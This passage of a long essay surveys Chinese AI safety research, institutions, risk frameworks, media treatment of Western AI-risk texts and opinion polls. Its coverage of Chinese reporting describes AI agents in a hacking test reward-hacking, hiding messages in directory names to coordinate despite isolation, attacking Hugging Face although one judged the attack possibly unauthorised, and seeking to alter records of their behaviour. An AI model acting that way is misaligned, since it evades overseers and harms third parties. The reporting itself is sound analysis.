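These are mostly senior scientists, and engineers who build models may think differently. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September 2026 post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who optimises kernels, the small programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Liu expects AI to match him at this within a year. He keeps working because other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped, and because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. He sees two possible futures, communism or the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video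 game in which corporations run everything, and the AI doesn't act against everyone in either of them.

The company leaders talk openly about self-improvement. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to do most human work but don't yet expect it to go far beyond people. That would explain why they discuss self-improvement so calmly, because in the original argument the danger comes from what happens after AI passes the human level.

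### Counting the papers

Nearly all the figures on Chinese safety research come from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that once put on lectures about alignment. It now also publishes reports, runs its own tests and acts as a go-between. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief its staff. Because Concordia wants the field to grow, the way it compiles its figures deserves close attention.

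| Period | Frontier safety papers per month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 on average | 13 (October 2023 list, lower bar) |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | about 36 | |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The first two rows come from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Researchers collected papers and preprints with substantial Chinese authorship, and kept only those about large models or AI for scientific research. They left out work on smaller models, military AI and protecting AI systems against theft. They counted a group as key if someone in it was among the last two or three authors, who usually direct the research, on at least three papers.

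EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the later figures, from Concordia's July 2026 report. Monthly output rose almost fourfold in about two years. The last two rows each cover a single month, which can be unusually high, but the trend is too large to be explained by timing. The number of groups is harder to compare. Groups publish more as a field grows, so more of them meet any fixed threshold, and the change between the first two lists came from raising the threshold.

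The 11 groups on the 2024 list were not all Chinese in the same sense. One belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, and another was ByteDance's responsible AI team, whose safety researchers were working in the United States. Most of the others were at universities, especially in Beijing and Shanghai, and universities still account for 20 of the 28 groups on the latest list.

In the 2024 count, alignment was the most popular topic. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong (杨耀东) studied how to align AI with a whole society, and how a weaker model could correct a stronger one, which is a small version of people supervising a superintelligence. Tsinghua's groups did much of the work on robustness. One group, with Zhang Bo's company RealAI, used altered images to fool two leading American models. The group also attacked systems made of several AI agents by simulating a team of attackers who talked to one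 another.

Some Chinese tests are much closer to the original argument. Tianjin University's OpenEval includes questions about power-seeking and self-awareness, and Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and psychological manipulation. Concordia found very little research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. This was a serious gap because the 2021 paper had named uninterpretable models as one of its three sources of risk.

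The gap has since begun to close. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers recent Chinese papers on interpretability and the security of AI agents. An earlier issue of the newsletter, *AI Safety in China #23*, covered work on safer protein-design models and on measuring whether agents copy themselves.

Much of this research, like alignment training in general, can serve censorship as well as safety. The rise in papers is therefore good evidence that more researchers can do this work, but weaker evidence that more of them fear human extinction from AI.

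Independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for, Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk, as cited by EconoTimes. Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has published the share for AI safety. Foreign foundations can't easily fill the gap. Under Chinese law, a foreign non-profit must either register an office or work through a Chinese partner and send the money through the partner's bank account. A researcher who wants to work on loss of control therefore usually needs a job at a university, a state laboratory or a company, and has to fit in with its priorities.

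### A national institute without a budget

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety, and some of China's best-connected experts wanted China to have one too. Singer and colleagues traced what happened next through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. In June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Max Tegmark's comments led several Chinese panellists to voice support for a Chinese institute. The next month the Party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system but did not specify which risks it meant.

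Rival candidates for the Chinese institute soon appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and months went by without an official decision. Some candidates had websites that presented them as the institute. Zeng Yi announced a Chinese AI Safety Network in June, showed the United Nations a slide in September that gave the network a slightly different name, and later became head of a Beijing city institute.

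The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the industry ministry's think tank CAICT, so the government did not have to choose among them. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, became its public advocate, and Yao, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and Zeng are among its leading figures. Its most surprising member is an industrial development centre that has little connection with AI and is also under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues suggest that the centre may be there to represent development interests.

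The name also balances the two aims, putting "Safety" before "Development" in English and after it in Chinese. The founding document differs between languages too, though both versions refer to existential risk, in Chinese as 生存性风险, the term on the cover of Ord's book. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose such a risk, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. That is easier to promise because it doesn't require deciding in advance what level of danger is unacceptable.

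The Association had no separate staff, research teams or budget in 2025, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. It also tests new models, which the Association was not set up to do, although several members do so separately. The same three researchers report in a follow-up article for AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, that an official of China's main economic planning agency had confirmed the government's backing. They describe the Association as more of a platform for engagement than a system of supervision.

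The Association's main achievement so far has been to give people who worry about catastrophe an official place to say so. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 Shanghai conference records that the Association hosted the first plenary session there devoted to AI safety. At that session, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience were probably hearing some of the ideas for the first time.

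Zhou Bowen has since moved closer to rule-making. In 2026 he became chair of a new AI safety group in the standards committee TC260. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. His vice-chairs come from bodies including CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre and a research institute of the police ministry. The priorities the committee published four days later include agent safety and guardrails, but also data protection and chatbots that imitate people.

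### Red lines and risk scores

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework during WAIC in July 2025. It gives developers a procedure for deciding when a model has become too dangerous. Each kind of risk has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which marks what nobody should tolerate. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its makers can release it with routine monitoring. If the model falls between the two lines, they need stronger safeguards and tighter control over who can use it. If it crosses the red line, they should suspend its release, development or both.

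The lab then tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas:

- attacks on computer systems
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development without human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line. Most were good enough at changing people's opinions to fall in the yellow zone for persuasion. None reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research, though such results go out of date quickly. In a later round, the lab's researchers found that mixing as little as 1 to 5% of bad data into a model's training could make it dishonest about unrelated subjects, so careless data handling could cause the fault without malicious intent. This finding supports the argument's premise that alignment is an unsolved problem.

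The framework's one obvious weakness is that no one has the power to make a developer use it and stop at the red line. A laboratory that also builds models has to decide whether its own models have failed.

Concordia runs a separate monitoring platform that gives leading models a Risk Index in four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The index weighs what a model can do against how well its safeguards hold. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the record index for loss of control rose by 50% in a year, compared with 38% for biological risk, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risk. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Those for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose sharply and then fell, at least in some areas.

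These percentages show the highest score any model has reached so far, so they can never go down. One reckless release can raise them even if every other company has become more careful, which makes them a good measure of the worst case but not of the industry as a whole.

The 2026 results, both carried in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, were worse. In May, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, a few weeks after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. New tests may account for some of the August increase. The May result is more informative because it separates misuse from loss of control. Companies have strong commercial reasons to stop customers from misusing a model, and the public notices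 when they fail, but nobody complains about a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

Even the good news about misuse is limited in China, because many companies there let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the weights back.

### What the labs have promised, and what they do

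At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger protective action. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in Paris nine months later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign either time.

All three did sign the domestic pledge of December 2024, which closely resembles the Seoul text. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry organised it, and 17 companies joined. At WAIC in 2025 the Association presented a second version with slightly more on frontier risks. This time DeepSeek was not among the signatories, for unknown reasons. AI Frontiers also found that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance elsewhere patchy too.

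The promise to publish test results is the easiest to check. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. The firm found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had them by launch, and no safety disclosure at all for 813. A count of 857 models from nine companies must include many small or old ones that nobody would expect to threaten humanity, so the 3.6% figure exaggerates the problem. But nine timely reports in almost six years is very few, and if companies tested other models privately, outsiders have no way to know.

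The safety teams are also small. CMLKevin and Sun, who organise a Chinese AI safety community, estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (2026) that each of the main companies has five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. Employees told them that project leaders want their senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that slowing development is widely seen as too costly. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking donations to fix the problem, so they have a motive to stress it, but they often teach employees of these companies.

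They want to start with reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a training task without doing the task. When the phone and car maker Xiaomi released the environments it had used to train one of its models, two-thirds turned out to have leaks in their logs that a model could exploit. A model trained in such environments may learn to look for leaked answers. This is a small, real example of the problem in the paperclip story, where well-meaning designers reward the wrong thing.

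Words and resources match better at some places than at others.

Huang, who chairs BAAI, has called for spending as much on responding to AI's risks as on developing it, though he doubts that anyone will. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and later claimed, implausibly, that it had delayed GPT-5. More recently he has said that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp, and that the right response is a stronger shield. BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research.

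**Shanghai AI Lab.** Zhou Bowen is newer to the subject than Huang and his theory is vague, but his laboratory has co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's latest report, and it does some of China's best testing for dangerous capabilities. Its flagship project, SafeWork, is less convincing. Zhou describes it as a move from making AI safe to making safe AI, but the lab trained its main model, SafeWork-R1, on worked examples and then on problems with checkable answers, much as other developers train reasoning models.

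**Zhipu** was first to sign at Seoul, and it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Zhipu had disclosed more about how it assesses risk, but its reviewers found that the companies they graded still did too little about important categories of risk. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself, which will require it to address such risks much better.

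*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) says that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. Private testing is better than none, but other developers can't learn from it or check it. Concordia's newsletter has also covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking.

In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had taken steps to curb cyber offence. Concordia had already seen progress against misuse, the risk these steps address, but none against loss of control.

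**ByteDance**, which owns TikTok, has made the most visible recent change. In August 2026 it reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same top level as its video app Douyin, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October its research unit, Seed, announced its own department for alignment and preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report that Seed is the first frontier laboratory in China to have such a department.

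ByteDance said the new department would make models follow human intentions, improve the safety of agents and guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Guan Cong reported for the business news outlet Caixin. This is close to Bostrom's sense of alignment and has nothing to do with censorship. The company began by recruiting ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). If CMLKevin and Sun's estimate is right, that is at least as many people as the whole safety staff of a typical Chinese competitor.

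The companies face little outside pressure to do more. CAICT's safety evaluations are voluntary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Lee adds that breaking the rules on political content can endanger a company's business immediately. A manager with only one safety engineer to spare would therefore assign them to political content first.

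### How much of it is borrowed?

Yao's speech alone shows that people in China discuss the risks of AI, though some American observers have doubted it. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank in Washington, told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected China had no parallel conversation about these risks. Some posters on English-language forums in 2023 had a better-informed doubt. They thought that a handful of enthusiasts were translating Western ideas and almost nobody was doing technical work.

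Most of the ideas came from abroad, as the sceptics say. The 2021 paper drew on Bostrom, the domestic company pledge follows the one from Seoul, and Zhou's graph appeared soon after METR's. Shanghai AI Lab ran its tests on software from Britain's institute. Chinese groups have also worked to improve Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles.

Chinese researchers build on other people's methods, as researchers everywhere do, and using the same software makes results easier to compare. This doesn't make their research less real, and they have also made some modest findings that they could not have got from translations of Western work. Shanghai AI Lab built FLAMES, a benchmark that tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as harmlessness. The Tianjin group tested whether controlling a model's values in one language also controls them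 in another, which would be hard to learn from English alone. At the University of Hong Kong, Ma Yi (马毅) has led work on a model architecture designed to be mathematically interpretable from the start, so that people don't have to decode an opaque one afterwards.

The claim that almost nobody in China did technical safety work was already doubtful by late 2023. It is plainly wrong now that the field has produced 57 papers in a month, though the range of topics may still be narrow. A reader who commented on *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* searched a map of scientific literature for clusters of safety research in which Chinese authors had written more than a tenth of the papers, and found only eight. The main topics were attacks on models, explainability and safe reinforcement learning. This was only a quick search, but it fits Concordia's early finding that Chinese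 groups were strong on robustness.

Paper counts also don't measure whether anyone with power over a model reads the papers. Lee judges that the people in China who worry about frontier risks have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Most of these people work at universities and can't delay a model's release, though they can publish warnings about it.

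## What do Chinese media do with Western warnings now?

In 2015, Chinese readers waited weeks for a translation of Tim Urban's essay on superintelligence. In 2025, AI Era published its account of *AI 2027* less than a day after the scenario came out, and it covered Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" about as quickly in January 2026. Both texts are awkward for mainland editors, because *AI 2027* describes China as a rival that steals American technology and "The Adolescence of Technology" calls China's ruling party a danger to the world.

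### Four texts and 61 articles

The best evidence on how Chinese media handle such texts comes from Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, who classified 61 mainland items about four of them. All four predict superintelligent AI within a few years, but they differ about what to do. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, calls for the United States to stay ahead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. *AI 2027* tells the story of a race between the United States and China. Amodei's essay covers the main dangers of powerful AI and possible defences.

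| Text | Chinese items | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (2024) | 13 | hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) | 6 | hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | more than 20 | over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) | more than 20 | over 1 million |

Most items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Duff thinks the later texts did better partly because DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made Chinese readers more interested in very advanced AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because "Superintelligence Strategy" came out only a month before *AI 2027* and drew less than a third as many articles. The kind of text matters too, since a policy paper about deterrence lacks the plot and countdown of *AI 2027*. Money also attracts readers, and Aschenbrenner's essay had a second wave of Chinese coverage about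 a year after publication, when his hedge fund reported high returns.

Duff found that 85% of the 61 items were neutral, meaning that they took no position on what they summarised. He describes the overall pattern as serious, sympathetic engagement, and some of the reactions he quotes are sympathetic. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff. But only about nine items took any position, and Duff doesn't say how many of those agreed with the warnings. A neutral summary may come from a writer who is convinced, or from one who is cautious, in a hurry or mainly interested in clicks. Zhihu users, who had less reason to be neutral, were divided over *AI 2027*. Some called it half science fiction, written to influence American policy, and many complained that it was biased against China.

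The study has other limits. Duff classified the items himself, and someone else might have drawn the line between neutral and approving differently. His sample could not include articles that censors had already deleted. The 61 items also aren't 61 independent readings of the originals. Several early Chinese articles said *AI 2027* was 76 pages long, when it is 71, so their writers had probably copied from one another.

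Only 43% of the items mentioned competition between the United States and China, mostly in passing, although it is a central theme of all four texts. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* (about 12 items) and 18% for Amodei's essay (about four). If Duff counted each item once, about ten of the 19 items on the other two texts also mentioned it, which makes Amodei's essay the exception.

One likely reason is that a writer can hardly retell *AI 2027* without the race, but can easily skip China when retelling Amodei's essay, where it appears mainly in one of the five parts. The other is that Amodei's accusation is much worse. In *AI 2027*, China is a competitor that falls behind and cheats. Amodei thinks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has the clearest path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

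### A louder headline and a shorter timeline

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, opens calmly. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution, calls its scenario a "best guess", and lists the trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback behind it. AI Era's headline announced that "the doomsday timeline is here" and that in 2027 superintelligence takes over the world and humans become NPCs, the background characters in a video game. The headline left out one of the scenario's two endings, in which people slow down and keep some control.

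AI Era made the danger from machines sound more certain than the original scenario did, but it left out China. Its timeline goes straight from the automation of programming in early 2026 to the first job losses late that year, skipping the original's chapter about China waking up to the importance of AI. It also omits the theft of an American model by Chinese agents in February 2027. AI Era kept the central warning that by December 2027 people have only a few months left to control their own future, and it ended by quoting critics who found the scenario unscientific.

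Sina Finance, a mass-audience financial site, and The Paper, a state-owned newspaper, both republished the article, so a cut made by one WeChat account spread to both without anyone having to order it.

### One translation, line by line

The near-complete translation of Amodei's essay by Wall Street News is a better test, because when an editor prints almost everything, leaving out a sentence is a deliberate choice. The brokerage site Longport carries an English version of the article, Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026). Because the essay was translated into Chinese and then back into English, this version is good evidence of which passages are missing but not of the exact Chinese wording. The table compares it with Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, mainly the part about governments and companies that might use AI to seize power.

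| Amodei's original | Wall Street News |
|---|---|
| AI could lead to a global totalitarian dictatorship | Missing |
| Four tools for seizing power: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice | Surveillance missing |
| TikTok may spread CCP propaganda to children | Missing |
| Actors "in order of severity": the CCP, democracies, other undemocratic countries with large datacentres, AI companies | CCP missing, so democracies come first |
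| The United States should not sell chips, chip-making tools or datacentres to the CCP | Missing |
| China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity | Kept |
| Ukraine and Taiwan are democracies under attack and need help | Kept |
| Democracy may be the only workable form of government once powerful AI exists | Kept |
| Overreacting to bioterrorism could produce an autocratic surveillance state | Missing |

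Duff noticed that the paragraph about the CCP was missing and described the rest of the argument as intact. But the cuts go beyond that paragraph and remove every sentence in this part of the essay that names the Party.

Some of the cuts are noticeable. The paragraph on strategic advice still refers to the "three" strategies above it, although only two remain. Later, Amodei discusses surveillance as an item on a list that no longer includes it. Because the sentence about not selling chips to the CCP is gone, readers reach an attack on the arguments for "this sale" without having read about any sale. An attentive reader could still work out who the buyer is, because Amodei next compares the trade to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then describes China's lag in chips.

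The most misleading change removes the CCP from the top of Amodei's ranking, so he appears to fear democratic governments more than anyone else. In the original, he calls democracies the immune system that the world needs against autocracies, though he warns that it could turn on its own body.

Wall Street News also wrote its own introduction to the translation, which changes the emphasis without cutting anything. Loss of control is the first of Amodei's five dangers, but in the introduction it is one phrase in a list, while economic growth and the loss of office jobs have a section to themselves. The introduction even presents Anthropic's methods for giving a model good values as a defence against misuse by people. The headline has an exclamation mark, and the introduction says that AI better than Nobel Prize winners is highly likely within one or two years. In the translation, Amodei says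 this might happen but could take considerably longer, and he asks people to avoid sensational talk of doom.

### Who decided on the cuts?

One explanation is that people who follow technology want to know what the machines will do and are bored by geopolitics. This fits the small response to "Superintelligence Strategy" and the investors' website that puts growth and jobs near the top. It doesn't explain why sentences are missing from the translation. Leaving them in would have done no harm, and removing them made the text harder to follow.

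A general official order probably doesn't explain what happened to the sentences. Such orders do exist, and in 2017 one told Chinese websites not to carry AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie. But a general order should have produced more uniform results. Duff found that all four originals were freely accessible in mainland China, and that some Chinese articles dealt with the passages about China directly. A censor would also be unlikely to remove a mention of TikTok but leave in a call to defend Taiwan, or the suggestion that dictatorship has no future.

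Duff therefore thinks individual writers and editors made most of the cuts themselves. The evidence favours this, since they handled the same problem in different ways. One WeChat account wrote about misusing AI to seize power without saying who might do it. A headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". A blogger on a site for programmers labelled *AI 2027* a science fiction article and kept the race, the theft and even Taiwan. That blogger had 24 readers after two weeks, and so had less to lose than someone with a large audience.

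A Chinese language model may have made some of the cuts. Regulators require such models to avoid the subject of the Party, so a model used to translate the essay could drop sentences about it without marking the omissions. This is only a guess, but it would explain the gaps, which a careful editor would probably have hidden.

Self-censorship and instruction overlap, because editors learn from past instructions what the next one might forbid. But the evidence suggests that nobody in authority had paid much attention to these texts. Duff concluded in May 2026 that China had no coherent, state-led account of superintelligence. He also found the same openness beyond the four texts. In April the American senator Bernie Sanders had held a panel on existential risk with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, and several Chinese sites carried a commentary that stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty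 like those on nuclear weapons.

### September 2026: an engineer resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, left Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with everyone's lives, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

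Chinese media reported the story the next day, and many headlines used the gambling image. One example is Xiaoxiao (小小, 2026), *拿所有人的命在赌！一条离职贴被刷1.5亿次，炮轰OpenAI和Anthropic铤而走险*, a NetEase article that also appeared on Sina. Its headline opens with "gambling with everyone's lives!" and then gives the number of views, by then 150 million.

Chinese-language coverage was less reliable on the date of the catastrophe. A post by the Chinese-language forum 一亩三分地, *27岁AI研究员彻底退圈，发出严厉警告！曾任职OpenAI、Anthropic* (2026), gave it as the end of the century (本世纪末) instead of the end of the decade (本十年末). The phrases differ by one word, but the mistake moves the danger to a time when most readers will be dead. Yin (尹, 2026), in *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职*, gave the correct decade in the text, but the headline read "within ten years", which is closer to Hubinger's estimate than to Coxon's.

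#### What the long articles explained

The fullest account is a long article of 17 September in 南风窗, under the headline that pulling the plug is no use either. The phrase goes back to an interview in which Coxon, asked how AI could kill everyone, mentioned *The Terminator* and said a capable system could copy itself to countless computers. The writer, who signs as 笛苇, sets out most of the original argument accurately, including the paperclip machine and the point that it needs no malice to do harm.

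笛苇 also describes OpenAI's July break-out as evidence that the risk exists outside researchers' imaginations. The hacking test had 898 problems, 198 of which no model had solved. When the AI agents got stuck, they looked for shortcuts to the answers (reward hacking). One agent discovered that it could hide messages in the directory names of a software store inside OpenAI, and other agents found the messages. Within days, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. About 700 of them took some part in the attack on Hugging Face. In its recorded reasoning, one model acknowledged that the attack might be unauthorised, then decided that it would help to get the answer.

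The section on recursive self-improvement is just as careful. It quotes Anthropic's statement that AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people, and gives figures for how much of the work companies have automated. Claude wrote over 80% of the new code in Anthropic's code base by May 2026. In one safety experiment, two human researchers closed about 23% of a performance gap in a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But more than half of the successful longer tasks at OpenAI still needed a person to step in at least once. 笛苇 warns that a small fault in a model's goals could pass from one generation to the next and grow faster than people can find it.

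The article also says that the important thing is not whether a model awakens to some science-fiction "consciousness". Many of the Chinese philosophers who answered Bostrom had made consciousness the central question, but this general-interest magazine explained to a mass readership why the argument doesn't depend on it.

Other writers focused on why AI companies don't stop. *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes a prisoner's dilemma. Each company expects a less careful one to take the lead if it slows down, so they all keep going, though all might prefer to slow down together. The article's best evidence is a change in Anthropic's own rules. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if the risk became too high. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only if it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. A company in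 a close race might never meet the first condition.

#### Whose motives?

The Chinese coverage mostly took Coxon to be sincere. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by talking up the company's value. 南风窗 mentions this, and China Newsweek's (中国新闻周刊) *27岁天才，突然辞职* (2026) opens with it. This is a good answer to the suspicion that talk of doom is marketing. However, it supports only Coxon's honesty, not his forecast, and it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic.

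Writers were harder on the companies. In *Anthropic研究员因“失控”AI担忧辞职，安全隐忧蔓延顶级实验室*, written for the investors who read Wall Street News, Zhao Ying (赵颖) presented Coxon's warning as a threat to Anthropic's planned share sale at a valuation of $2 trillion, whereas sceptics treat it as advertising. She noted that Anthropic had attracted investors with its reputation for responsibility, which departures like Coxon's would damage.

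*因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (Phoenix Tech 凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that Coxon accused Anthropic of having done much to start the race towards self-improvement, forcing OpenAI to drop products such as its video generator Sora. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders were too wary of the Chinese and American governments and did not believe negotiation was possible. Chinese readers who disliked Amodei's views on their country could now find a Western safety advocate who partly agreed with them.

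笛苇 covers the sceptics at length. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called predictions of human extinction "complete nonsense" and joked that nothing creates demand like creating a problem. Trump rang Huang on stage to say that AI would not take over the world. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, worried that large companies would use safety rules, together with exemptions from competition law, to keep newcomers out.

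笛苇 ends the article by questioning the motives of both sides. A great slowdown may be a way to monopolise the lead in the name of safety, while its opponents shout about innovation and national competition and ignore what AI agents have already done. All of them talk about the fate of humanity, 笛苇 writes, and perhaps none of them represents it. This is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, since a company can profit from a true warning.

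#### How did state outlets differ?

Ownership matters less here than the kind of outlet. China Newsweek belongs to the state news agency China News Service, and its article is as informative as any of the commercial ones and more cautious. It gives the year 2030 in brackets so that readers don't mistake the decade for the century. It reports that at least 20% of the OpenAI agents showed an interest in altering the records of their behaviour because they wrongly believed that an automatic grader would check how they had found their answers. It also notes that the agents were already carrying out a hacking exercise with some safeguards switched off.

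The magazine also describes incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic mainly blamed its own mistakes in setting up the tests and found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, reminds readers that saying a model "tries" to do something is only shorthand. But the magazine doesn't play down the warning. It says the trouble with Coxon's fear is that he is far from the only one who holds it.

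The contrast is sharper with official comment on the same events, such as the *Global Times* editorial that called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper's English edition also suspected American executives of protecting their market, much as 笛苇 did, but 笛苇 also had this suspicion about opponents of a slowdown.

Chinese writers still differed over whether to mention China. Yin and Zhao both published articles on 9 September that relied on the *Wall Street Journal*. Yin kept Coxon's view that new Chinese competitors made compromises on safety even harder to avoid. Zhao wrote about competitive pressure but named no Chinese company. The difference again suggests that individual writers decide whether to mention China.

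The 南风窗 article doesn't mention any Chinese laboratory either. It explains in detail how American companies are automating their own research and why they can't agree to stop, but it leaves out that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself and that MiniMax already has AI write most of its new code.

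## Do the Chinese public and Chinese students share the fear?

People who argue about *AI 2027* on Zhihu were already interested in the subject. Polls can reach people who weren't, but very few have asked anyone in China about extinction or loss of control. In three that did, between 2021 and 2025, the share of people who expressed fear was 68%, 17% and 30%. The pollsters asked different questions of different people, so these figures don't show that fear fell, then rose.

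### Dangerous, and worth building

Zeng Yi ran the earliest of the three polls. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid replies, collected online between 18 May and 14 July 2021. Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to mean any system that equals or surpasses people in every kind of intelligence, a definition that doesn't mention consciousness.

When asked "Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?", 68.41% of respondents answered yes, and 77.13% answered yes to "Do you think Strong AI should be developed?" If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them (68 + 77 − 100) saw an existential risk in strong AI and still thought it should be developed. Among the 63 respondents with honours from China's AI and computing societies or from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, 72% saw the risk and 79% favoured development.

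A person can hold both views, as Bostrom did in 2003. The question doesn't ask how large the risk is, so someone who puts it at one in a thousand can truthfully answer yes. About 69% of respondents also thought strong AI could live in harmony with people, and in their written answers many looked forward to higher productivity and an easier life. But when respondents described the dangers in their own words, their most common worry was that people would be unable to control AI.

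The sample was unrepresentative of the Chinese public. Zeng and Sun posted the questionnaire openly and shared it on WeChat, so people who already cared about the question were more likely to open it. About 29% of the respondents worked in AI and another 27% in other natural sciences.

Zeng's group surveyed people online again in spring 2023, days after the open letter calling for a pause appeared. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) covers 566 responses received up to 4 April. About 27% supported a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and nearly 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. Another 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it wouldn't work. Zeng had signed the letter, so he had no obvious reason to understate support for it.

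In the same poll, 91% wanted a mandatory "ethics, safety, and governance framework" for every large model used in social services. This was easy to support because nobody had described the framework. The answers from people who worked on large models are more informative. Among them, 46% opposed the pause and 81% supported the framework, which means many wanted rules without a pause.

### What the students said

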